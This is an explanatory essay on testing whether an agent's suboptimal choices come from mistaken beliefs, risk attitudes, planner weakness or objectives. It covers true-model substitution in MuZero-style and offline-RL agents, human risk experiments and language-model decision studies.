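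These experiments changed how the agents searched during training and did not give any robot the true model, so we cannot tell from them how large a deviation would survive the substitution. But correcting an agent's transition probabilities would not by itself correct inflated values at the end of its plans. The remedy of using the lowest of ten estimates could also mislead an experimenter, because the agent will tend to avoid unfamiliar actions, which looks like a dislike of risk.

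### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows how often each of the five agents would take the gamble after one change to the original test. All of them have the true model throughout.

| Change | Penalises failure | Discounts | Risk-averse | Weak planner | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | Never | Never | 62% |
| Enough search to find the best plan | Never | Never | Never | Always | 62% |
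| Gamble pays 65 or 45 with equal odds | Never | Never | Always | Never | 62% |
| All payoffs ten times larger | Always | Never | Never | Never | 99% |
| Gamble pays as soon as the sure 50 | Never | Always | Never | Never | 62% |
| Intended reward function installed | Always | Never | Never | Never | 62% |
| Gamble replaced by a certain 55 | Always | Never | Always | Never | 62% |

The most direct way to test the agent's planner is to give an exact solver the true model and the agent's own reward function, discount rate and risk attitude. If the solver accepts a gamble that the agent refuses, the refusal comes from an error in the agent's planning. If the solver also refuses, the agent's objective or risk attitude is enough to explain the refusal. The reverse substitution instead gives a solver the agent's beliefs and the intended objective.

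When a world is too large to solve exactly, the experimenter can only give the agent more time to search. If the agent improves, that suggests the planner was at fault, but the planner may be at fault even if the agent doesn't improve. A much larger search budget may still be far too small, as in Chang's chain, and a search guided by inflated values can get worse as it examines more actions.

Changing the spread of the payoffs while keeping their average at 55 is a good test of risk attitude. The risk-averse agent values an even chance of 65 or 45 at 52.5, so it accepts. The penalty agent still refuses if it counts the lower payoff as a failure, because its penalty depends on whether a failure occurs, not on how much money it loses.

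Rescaling helps identify a fixed penalty, since 25 points matter much less when the prize is 1,000. It also makes the random agent more accurate, because the better option's advantage grows from 5 points to 50. But it cannot rule out a risk attitude, since the 80% CVaR agent's threshold does not depend on the stakes.

If the reward function is a separate component, the experimenter can replace it as they replaced the environment model. An agent that then behaves optimally probably had the wrong reward function. But a designer can make an agent cautious by writing diminishing returns into its rewards, so that a payoff of 100 counts for less than twice as much as a payoff of 50. Installing the intended rewards would remove this caution too, and the experimenter could not tell from the result alone whether to call the caution an objective or a risk attitude.

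Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their tests of language models but did not try to resolve it. Someone who chooses a small sure amount over a chance at a much larger one may want certainty, or may have little use for more money.

One way to do so is to measure how much the agent would give up for different sure amounts. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 0.6 because it values 100 only 1.67 times as much as 50. If it will wait at most 50 minutes for a sure 50, it should wait at most 83 minutes for a sure 100, provided that each minute of waiting reduces its utility by the same amount. The CVaR agent, which has the same threshold, would wait 100 minutes. Neither choice involves risk, so the difference in waiting times must come from how the agents value the payoffs.

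### A robot that will not go upstairs

Suppose the parcel robot can leave a parcel at the front desk for a guaranteed 50 points or take it to an office upstairs. The upstairs delivery earns 100 points if the recipient is in, which is 80% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Reaching the office takes five correct actions in a row, with ten possible actions at each step, and any mistake ends the trip without a reward. The experimenter gives the robot the true model, and the robot goes to the front desk in all 50 trials. It earns an average of 30 points less per delivery than it would by going upstairs without making a mistake.

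The robot may be very risk-averse. If it averages only the worst 30% of outcomes, it values the upstairs delivery at 33 and prefers the sure 50. Or it may not dislike risk but have a weak planner that tries 1,000 of the 100,000 possible sequences at random. That planner has about a 1% chance of finding the route each time, so 50 visits in a row to the front desk would be unsurprising.

Two follow-up tests separate these explanations. In one, the planner tries 500,000 sequences, which gives it a 99% chance of finding the route. In the other, the upstairs delivery earns exactly 80 every time, but the route stays as hard to find. The table shows what each robot will almost always do:

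| Test | Risk-averse, good planner | Risk-neutral, weak planner | Risk-averse, weak planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model only | Front desk | Front desk | Front desk |
| More search | Front desk | Upstairs | Front desk |
| Certain 80 | Upstairs | Front desk | Front desk |
| Both changes | Upstairs | Upstairs | Upstairs |

The last column shows why the experimenter should also make both changes together. A robot with both flaws does not respond to either change alone. With more search, it finds the route but rejects the risk. With a guaranteed 80, it would accept the offer but can't find the route. An experimenter who ran only the separate tests might wrongly rule out both explanations and conclude that the robot has a strange objective.

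### Removing the risk but keeping the calculation

In the robot example, an agent offered a guaranteed 80 still has to search for the route, but it no longer has to work out an average. If the experimenter suspects that the agent fails at averaging, the riskless version must require that calculation too. For example, a 55% chance of 100 points could be replaced with 100 drawers, 55 of which contain one point each. The agent collects the contents of every drawer, so the total is certain, but the agent still has to add it up.

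Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, ran a test like this on people. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the risky version, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 in this example. In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 gambles and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a series of fixed amounts.

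With gambles, people undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse with losses. They also gave losses more weight than gains when a gamble included both. Both patterns, which economists usually attribute to attitudes to risk and loss, also appeared in the mirrors, where there was no risk. The first was about 97% as strong there, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. Of the participants, 82% showed the combined pattern without risk, and 14% showed it only when risk was present. People with larger deviations in one version also tended to have larger deviations in the other (correlation 0.68).

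Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a risk preference is a mistake people make because such options are hard to value. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The results weakened somewhat among university students who received more training and five times the incentives. In that group, the first pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and the extra weight on losses was 54% as strong.

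Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and still showed the usual pattern with gambles. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% made this kind of error with the mirrors and that everyone else was much closer to the correct values.

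Confused answers alone can create the pattern. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will average about $12.50, which is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50. The same person will make the same errors with gambles. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, therefore attributes the correlation between the mirror and gamble versions to this noise as well.

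Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on their use of the median. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, average valuations of the mirrors were wrong in the usual direction, as were about 75% of the deviations. The correlation between mirrors and gambles also remained strong in this group. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who improved as they went along, so an early mistake does not prove lasting confusion. Both sides may be right about the numbers, because roughly half of the careful participants could value a mirror correctly while most of the others' errors were in the same direction.

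Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can occur without risk but rejects Oprea's conclusion. A tendency can affect both risky and riskless choices and still be a genuine part of how someone responds to risk. Oprea uses "preference" only for what a person would want after valuing the options correctly, whereas economists often use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. For an AI agent, the distinction affects the remedy. A better planner might help an agent that miscalculates averages, but it will not help one that calculates them correctly and still favors better odds.

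*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger series of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a fixed amount and an alternative, which was either a chance of winning $30 or, in the version without risk, a certain payment equal to that gamble's average. The fixed amount was $1 above the average half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone who always chose the option with the higher average would pick the fixed amount in 50% of cases. With risk, people picked the fixed amount 74% to 78% of the time. Without risk, they picked it 64% of the time in the first version of the experiment, and between 53% and 56% in versions that made the absence of risk clearer.

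Many of the people who still showed the pattern seem to have thought they were gambling. When participants had wrongly described a riskless option as risky, they chose the fixed amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they had not. Even with explicit reminders that there was no risk, people picked the lower payment in 20% to 27% of the riskless choices, but these errors came closer to cancelling out. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the similarity arose mainly because participants confused the two kinds of task. Their results substantially weaken Oprea's case, though they do not rule out that calculation errors sometimes contribute to apparent risk aversion.

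An experimenter can avoid some of these problems with a planning agent. If the agent has a separate environment model, the experimenter can check that the model assigns probability 1 to the riskless payment, which rules out the agent wrongly predicting a gamble. Using fixed amounts equally far above and below the average, as Bernheim and colleagues did, prevents random choices from looking like caution. But the agent may still have learned a rule of thumb for gambles that it also applies to anything resembling one. Then it would refuse the riskless version too, and the experimenter would need the exact solver or a change in spread to tell whether the agent was following the rule or failing to calculate.

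## When does the substitution give the wrong verdict?

True-model substitution can give the wrong verdict in two ways. It can attribute a choice to the agent's beliefs when its attitude to uncertainty was the cause, because the true model removes the uncertainty along with any errors. It can also attribute a choice to the objective when false beliefs were the cause, because some beliefs are stored in parts of the agent that the experimenter did not replace. Problems with the planner or the simulator can cause either mistake.

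### Acting on the lowest of three estimates

Suppose an agent has trained three models on the same experience. Their estimates of the chance of winning a gamble for 100 points are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, and the true chance is 0.6. The agent always acts on the lowest estimate, so it values the gamble at 45 points and takes a sure 50 instead. On average, it gets 10 points fewer than it would by gambling.

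The experimenter now replaces all three estimates with the true probability. The lowest is then 0.6, so the agent gambles and the deviation disappears. The usual conclusion, that the agent held a mistaken belief, would be wrong, because its estimates were centred on the truth and the rule that made it refuse is still in place. If the next gamble has a true chance of 0.55 and the models' estimates are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, the agent will refuse again.

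*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) separates the attitude to chance when the probabilities are known from the attitude to doubt about the probabilities. It uses an inner risk measure for the first and an outer one for the second. In the paper's example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure how incomes are distributed. The inner measure covers the poorest 5%, and the outer measure covers the worst half of the distributions that the policymaker considers plausible.

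The true model leaves no doubt about the probabilities, so only the inner measure still has an effect. The table shows how three agents value the gamble:

| Agent | With its own three estimates | With the true 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, acts on the lowest estimate | 45 | 60 |
| 80% CVaR, averages over the estimates | 50 | 50 |
| 80% CVaR, acts on the lowest estimate | 31.25 | 50 |

The substitution detects the dislike of known risks in the second and third agents but misses the dislike of unknown odds in the first and third.

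An experimenter can expose the missing attitude by setting the three estimates by hand. With 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, the first agent values the gamble at 55 and accepts. If it refuses when the estimates are further apart but have the same average, the cause must be how it handles disagreement. The reverse substitution also helps, provided the exact solver receives the average of the estimates. The solver then accepts the gamble, which shows that the average belief does not lead to a worse choice. If it received only the lowest estimate, it would refuse, and the experimenter would again blame the agent's beliefs.

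### Pessimism inside the model

Designers often build this kind of caution into agents for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Its model may be badly wrong about actions that the recordings do not cover, and a planner looking for high rewards tends to find those errors. The method in *MOPO* (2020) therefore plans with a reduced reward,

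$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Methods of this kind usually measure $u$ by how much several learned models disagree, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

In the three-estimate example, the predicted average winnings are 45, 60 and 75, with a standard deviation of about 12. If $\lambda$ is 1, the agent values the gamble at about 48 and refuses it. Under the true model, the penalty is zero and the value is 60. The penalty disappears by design, since the theory behind *MOPO* guarantees the optimal policy when the dynamics are perfect and $u$ is zero.

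RAMBO, another offline method, has no separate penalty that an experimenter could go on computing with the old models. It trains the model to fit the recordings and also to make the agent's current policy score badly. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\hat{P}} \left\{ \lambda V^{\pi}_{\hat{P}} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right] \right\},$$

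where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings. The second term favours models that fit the recordings, and the first favours models in which the policy does poorly. The resulting predictions mix belief with caution, and replacing the model removes both.

The mixture is hard to control. RAMBO's designers set $\lambda$ to 0.0003. When Qiao and colleagues raised it to 0.05 or 0.1 on one set of recordings, the estimated values fell sharply, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Their own method, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states about as bad as the worst state within a chosen distance of the recorded one. A larger distance makes the agent more cautious, so the designer's preference for caution is stored in the model as a prediction about the world.

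Checking the model's accuracy may not reveal that it is pessimistic. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the last layer of a cart-pole model to lower the controller's reward without making the model less accurate on its test data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. A better check is to repeat the training on the same recordings with the rewards reversed. A model trained only to predict should change little, but a pessimistic one will now err in the opposite direction.

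### When is this caution reasonable?

An agent that chooses among many options tends to pick one that it overrates. Suppose it instead computes a lower bound $R^-(a)$ on the average reward $R(a)$ of each option and picks the option $\hat{a}$ with the highest bound. If the bounds are valid and $a^*$ is the best option, then $R(\hat{a}) \geq R^-(\hat{a}) \geq R^-(a^*)$, so

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat{a}) \leq R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

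*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best option. An agent that trusts its point estimates can be misled by the worst error among them.

For example, suppose one option is worth 60, and the agent's estimate of it is off by at most 5. Twenty others are each worth 40, and the agent's estimates of them can be off by up to 30. An agent that trusts its estimates will probably choose one of the twenty, because at least one of their estimates is likely to be above 65. An agent that subtracts the maximum error from each estimate will always choose the option worth 60.

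This protection helps less when the recordings leave out the best option. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recordings of one slot machine that paid out half the time, then let them choose between that machine and a second one for 100 rounds. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent stayed with the first machine whatever the second one paid. An agent that averaged over plausible models tried the second machine and then kept to the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the second machine was worse than the first, and much better when the second machine was better.

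Caution therefore makes most sense when the recordings already include good behaviour and the agent will have little chance to learn more. It is harder to defend in the three-estimate example if the estimates are equally plausible. With only one gamble available, the agent doesn't have to guard against many overrated options, and it gives up 10 points on average by refusing. In both cases, "mistaken beliefs" is a poor description of the agent. More data would correct this choice, but the agent would still be cautious wherever data were scarce.

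### How old beliefs survive the substitution

The opposite error can occur in an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose it can take a sure 50 points or walk to a table where it will play for 100. Its value function was trained on games simulated in a model where the chance of winning was $0.8p$, so it values being at the table at $80p$. When $p$ is 0.6, that is 48, so the agent takes the sure 50.

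The agent looks one step ahead, and its learned model already predicted correctly that walking to the table leads to the table. Substituting the true model therefore doesn't change that prediction, and the value function still returns 48. The agent is risk-neutral and has the intended objective, but its threshold stays at 0.625, as if it disliked risk or wanted something else. If it looked two steps ahead, its search would simulate the gamble with the true probability and value it at 60.

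A deeper search discounts the value function's errors more heavily, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it must run about 300 steps ahead to shrink them to 5% of their size. Refitting the value function under the true model is often a more practical check.

A policy prior can keep the true model from being used at all. At each point in its search tree, MuZero tries the action with the highest score

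$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value so far, $\pi(a)$ its prior probability, $N(a)$ the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ the total for all actions. Suppose that old beliefs have lowered the gamble's prior probability to 0.001. If untried actions start with a value of 0 and the sure option is worth 0.5, then with the constants that He and colleagues list for $c$, the search first tries the gamble after about 44,000 simulations. Until then, the true model has no chance to correct the agent's view of the gamble. An experimenter can detect this by counting how often the search tries each action, and can then repeat the test with a uniform prior.

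### When the true dynamics make an agent fail

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can learn false values even under a true model. They retrained offline agents with the real dynamics in place of the learned ones, keeping everything else the same, and many of the agents failed completely.

These agents learn from short imagined sequences that start from recorded states. Some states are so far from the recordings that a sequence can reach them only on its last step. The agent uses its value estimates for these states to update those of earlier states, but it never corrects them, because no sequence continues from there. If an estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier states and the agent learns to head for the overvalued state.

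The table shows scores for agents trained on a mix of mediocre and expert recordings, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. The first two columns of scores are for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty. The last column is for RAVL, the researchers' own method, which uses the lowest of several value estimates.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
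|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2D | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty penalty had been protecting the agents by accident. It was usually larger far from the recordings, which kept the agents away from the states with false values. With the true dynamics, the penalty fell to zero, so the agents lost this protection. But the effect depended on the task. With two other sets of recordings, the HalfCheetah agents scored about the same under either model.

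The researchers reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world. Under the final policy, the agent ignored the reward function and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of what it could reach. An observer who knew that the agent had learned from the true dynamics and rewards might well conclude that it had acquired a goal of its own. But when the researchers supplied correct values for the unreachable states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. This check works only where the correct values are available. The experiment also changed the model throughout training, so a swap at decision time might have a different effect.

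### Is a learned reward predictor a belief or an objective?

Many agents learn to predict rewards as well as next states. Ni and colleagues, for example, define the unknown environment as a single function that produces both. Under that definition, the true model includes the true rewards, and a wrong reward prediction is a mistaken belief. But the agent chooses its actions to maximise the predicted reward, so the predictor also seems to be part of its objective.

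Suppose the parcel robot earned 10 points in training for each parcel it handed to the recipient, who always stood on a blue mat. Its reward predictor learned to predict 10 points for leaving a parcel on a blue mat. When the recipient moves, the robot still goes to the mat. If the experimenter replaces only the transition probabilities with the true ones, the robot keeps going there, and the experimenter concludes that its objective is at fault. If the experimenter also replaces the reward predictor, the same robot goes to the recipient, and the experimenter concludes that its beliefs were at fault.

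One way to tell whether the predictor is a belief or part of the objective is to test whether evidence corrects it. The experimenter can let the robot leave several parcels on the mat and give it no points. If the robot lowers its prediction and starts looking for the recipient, the predictor is working as a belief about what earns points. If the designers froze the predictor after training, the robot will keep leaving parcels on the mat, and the predictor is better described as part of the objective. The same network can therefore act as a belief during training and as part of the objective afterwards.

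If the reward predictor always counts as a belief, the agent's objective is only to get as many points as possible, with some discount rate, and the test can no longer detect that the agent learned the wrong goal. An experimenter looking for wrong goals should replace the transitions first and the rewards in a separate run, and report both results.

### Models with no place for a true next state

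MuZero's model is meant to be value-equivalent, which He and colleagues define relative to a set of policies and value functions. For every member of the set, the model has to predict the correct total of the next $k$ rewards plus the discounted value of the state that follows, but it does not have to predict the state itself. A value-equivalent model could confuse red doors with blue ones if colour never affected the reward. A mismatch between its hidden states and the real ones therefore does not by itself show a mistaken belief that matters.

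The experimenter can still run the simulator and pass each observation through the agent's encoder, but the encoder is also learned. If the encoder discards the fact that a door is locked, a perfect simulator will not restore it. The agent will keep walking to the locked door, and the experimenter may conclude that reaching the door is its objective.

Decoding an agent's hidden states gives only partial evidence of what they contain. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero agents with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted boards stayed close to the real ones even over long sequences. In three Atari games, the predicted screens diverged from the real ones beyond the five steps used in training. In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded picture even when the encoder had just processed the real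 screen. But that agent scored 359, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder, so its hidden states probably still carried some information about the ball.

A more direct check is to change the fact and see whether the agent's outputs change. The experimenter can encode two observations that differ only in whether the door is locked, then compare the resulting values and policy priors. If neither output changes, the agent has lost the information somewhere between the observation and the decision.

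### The coin under the cup

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails. The agent can take a sure 60, or guess and win 100 if it is right. A guess is worth 50 on average, so the best choice is the sure 60. But a simulator copied from the real game contains the actual coin. If the coin is heads, every simulated guess of heads wins, so the search assigns that guess a value of 100. The agent then guesses correctly every time.

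Its average score is 100, and its regret is −40 compared with the best policy possible without seeing the coin. Regret further below zero than chance can explain is a clear sign of a leak. Hamrick and colleagues could not have used this check on the leak in Ms. Pacman, because the best possible score there is unknown.

A leak can also hide a risk attitude. The 80% CVaR agent refuses a 55% chance at 100 points in favour of a sure 50. With the leaky simulator, each gamble looks like a certain win or a certain loss, so the agent's risk aversion no longer affects its choices. It accepts the winning gambles, takes the sure 50 in place of the losing ones, and averages 77.5 points. An experimenter who saw only the improvement would wrongly attribute the agent's earlier caution to mistaken beliefs.

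To stop the leak, the program should keep everything the agent has observed and redraw the rest before each simulation. In the coin example, about half the simulations would then contain heads. If the agent has seen a clue, the program should draw from the probabilities given that clue. The search must also choose a guess before the simulated coin becomes visible, or it will plan to guess heads whenever the simulated coin is heads.

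To check the repair, the experimenter can toss the real coin again after the agent has guessed but before lifting the cup. An agent without hidden information will win as often as before. If the simulator still leaks, the agent's success rate will drop from 100% to about 50%.

### A planning horizon chosen for a worse model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor that defines the task, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from the one that the planner uses, $\gamma$. A lower $\gamma$ makes the planner look less far ahead. When the model comes from limited data, this can improve the agent's behaviour, because the planner has less opportunity to rely on errors in the model. With $n$ observations of each action in each state, they prove that the loss in value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more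 than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$ is the set of policies that would be optimal under some transition probabilities. The second term bounds the loss from the model's errors. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as data accumulate. The first term bounds the loss from looking less far ahead, and it remains even when the model is perfect. If $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is 0.99 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first term allows a loss of up to $90R_{\max}$, and the most any policy can be worth is $100R_{\max}$.

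In tests on 1,000 small random environments with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, the best planning discount averaged well below 0.99 and rose with more data. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same pattern when the planner's estimate gives more weight to the true transition probabilities. Neural models show a similar limit. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon for a planner with a fixed learned model was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual setting.

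An agent with a planning discount of 0.9 values a reward of 100 that arrives in 18 steps at only 15, so it takes a sure 50 now. If the experimenter installs the true model and keeps the planner's settings, the agent still takes the 50. It therefore looks impatient, but its designers may have chosen 0.9 only because its original model was poor.

Raising the discount to 0.99 would make the agent wait in either case, so that alone cannot settle the question. The experimenter needs to find out how the designers chose 0.9 and, if possible, repeat their procedure with the true model. Jiang and colleagues chose their discount by cross-validation: they planned with a model learned from part of the data and scored the plan in a model learned from the rest. The short horizon was a response to the old model's errors if the same procedure now selects 0.99, but it is part of the objective if the designers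 wrote 0.9 into the task itself.

The repeated tuning should use the agent's normal amount of search, because a short horizon can be sensible even with the true model if the planner can simulate only a few sequences. Jiang and colleagues also tested tree search with an accurate model on a puzzle called RockSample. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated sequences from 5,000 to 100,000.

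### When there is nothing left to learn

Agents that can gather new data often raise their value estimates where they are uncertain, whereas offline agents lower them. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, higher estimates encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results. Substituting the true model removes the uncertainty and therefore the reason to explore.

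Suppose that in each of 100 rounds, an agent can choose between a sure 50 points and a chance at 100. The chance of winning is the same in every round, and the agent considers 0.2 and 0.7 equally likely. Exploring the gamble for ten rounds is worth roughly 800 points on average, even though taking it in the first round looks like a mistake because it averages only 45 points. The ten trials lose only 50 points on average compared with the sure option, and they will usually reveal which probability is right. If it is 0.7, the agent can gamble in the remaining 90 rounds and gain an average of 20 points per round over the sure option.

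If the true chance of winning is 0.2 and the experimenter tells the agent so, it immediately stops gambling. The deviation disappears, so the experimenter concludes that mistaken beliefs caused it. The agent did not know the true chance, but its estimate may have been the best one available, and its early gambles were a good way to improve that estimate.

The experimenter can identify exploration by leaving the agent's own model in place and changing the number of rounds. An agent that gambles to learn should take the sure 50 if there is only one round, because it could not use what it learned. An agent that overestimates the odds or seeks risk will gamble anyway. This check works for agents that plan their exploration, but agents that add a fixed bonus to anything uncertain may keep exploring through the last round. For those, the experimenter can switch off the bonus and keep the learned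 model.

### Same behaviour, different verdicts

Because a dislike of risk can often be rewritten as a set of pessimistic probabilities, designers can put the same caution in different parts of an agent. The four agents below all value the gamble at 45 when the true chance of winning is 0.6, and all take a sure 50 instead:

| Where the caution is | Value with the true model | What the test blames |
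|---|---|---|
| A rule that acts on the lowest of three estimates | 60 | Beliefs |
| A single model trained to be pessimistic | 60 | Beliefs |
| A 15-point penalty computed by separate old networks | 45 | Objective or risk attitude |
| A value function trained in a pessimistic model | 45 | Objective or risk attitude |

All four agents could have learned from the same recordings, and their designers could have wanted the same degree of caution. Nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them choose, but the test gives different verdicts on them because their designers put the caution in different parts. The test shows which part of a particular agent contains the distortion, which helps an engineer who has to repair it.

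## What happens when a language-model agent is told the true probabilities?

A language model usually makes more consistent choices when its prompt states the relevant probability. But the statement can change how the model weighs the possible outcomes, so an experimenter cannot assume that its only effect is to correct the model's beliefs. Models that reason before answering mostly act correctly on a stated probability. Those that answer immediately make more errors, most of which look like poor optimisation rather than an attitude to risk.

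### A probability in the prompt

MuZero predicts the next state with one function, which an experimenter can replace with a simulator. A language model has no separate function to replace, because the same network weights produce its estimates, its apparent goals and its choice of words. Something inside the network may work like a probability, but an experimenter would have to find it before changing it.

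Stating the true probability in the prompt is the closest equivalent to substituting the true environment model. It gives the language model new evidence but doesn't replace its existing beliefs. The model may ignore the number or respond to how the prompt presents it. It may also treat the number as unreliable, sometimes with good reason, because prompts contain mistakes and the model may have other relevant information.

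A model that only partly believes the probabilities it is given is easy to mistake for a risk-averse one. Suppose a risk-neutral model chooses between a sure 50 points and a chance at 100, and underestimates every chance by 0.1. It takes the gamble only when the true chance is above 0.6. If the prompt states the true chance and the model settles halfway between that number and its own estimate, this threshold falls to 0.55. That is still above the 0.5 expected of a risk-neutral model with correct beliefs, so the model looks mildly risk-averse. To detect the partial doubt, the experimenter can raise the stated chance by 0.1 and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. This would make the gamble worth 10 points more to the model if it fully believed the prompt, but only 5 more if it gives its own estimate equal weight.

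### Where a language model's regret comes from

Sun and colleagues tested language models on data they constructed, so they knew every true probability. Each problem is a table of past cases and one new case. A case has up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. With five features, the table has 300 rows. In separate conversations, the model reports the probability that the new case is positive and decides whether to label it positive.

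The prompt gives the cost of a false positive, $c_{FP}$, and of a missed positive, $c_{FN}$, which always add up to 10. If $p$ is the probability of a positive outcome, the positive label costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average and the negative label costs $p\,c_{FN}$. The positive label is therefore better when $p$ is above $c_{FP}/10$. The experiment used nine of these thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

They then used the reverse substitution to split the regret into two parts. The belief loss is the regret of the action that the reported probability implies, and the optimisation residual is the rest of the regret.

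With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had no regret, and nor did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The table shows some of the results with five features, as fractions of the largest possible regret. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and reasoning effort | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|
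| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

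In GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reasoning removed most of the residual but none of the belief loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with or without reasoning.

Some of the belief loss arises because the prompt does not say that only the number of features matters. A model could instead look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one, although in a five-feature problem it might find only about five. When Sun and colleagues treated the frequency among exact matches as the true probability, total regret in these problems fell by 25% on average. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero, so the model's decisions fit the exact-match rule almost perfectly, and its beliefs count as mistaken only because it was not told that the number of features is what matters.

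### Actions that are better than the reported belief

The optimisation residual is negative when a model makes a better choice than its reported probability implies. Suppose the loss is 8 for a false positive and 2 for a missed positive, so the threshold for choosing the positive label is 0.8. The true probability is 0.84, but the model reports 0.76 and still chooses the positive label. That choice is correct, so its total regret is zero. The reported 0.76 implies the negative label, which has an expected loss of 1.68 instead of 1.28. The belief loss is therefore 0.40 and the residual is −0.40.

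Gemini 3.5 Flash showed this pattern on average. Its report and its decision came from separate conversations, so it may have used a better estimate for the decision than the one it reported. If so, its reported probability was a poor guide to the belief behind its action.

Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a hail-forecasting task, and their results support the idea that a model's decisions may not closely follow the probabilities it reports. Training it to report accurate probabilities lowered its belief loss by 0.125, but its total regret fell by only 0.024 when it decided in a separate conversation. When its reported probability stayed in view, regret fell by 0.111. Training it on decisions alone lowered regret by 0.184 and belief loss by just 0.020. An experimenter who gives such a model's reported probabilities to an exact solver may be testing beliefs that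 the model hardly uses.

### Giving the model its own estimate

To test whether GPT-5.5 was deciding poorly or acting on beliefs different from those it reported, Sun and colleagues showed it its own reported probability and had it choose an action. In one version, the data also stayed in the conversation. In the other, the model saw only the probability and the costs. The table shows how often it chose the action that the reported probability implied.

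| Reasoning | Separate conversations | Data and reported probability in view | Reported probability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
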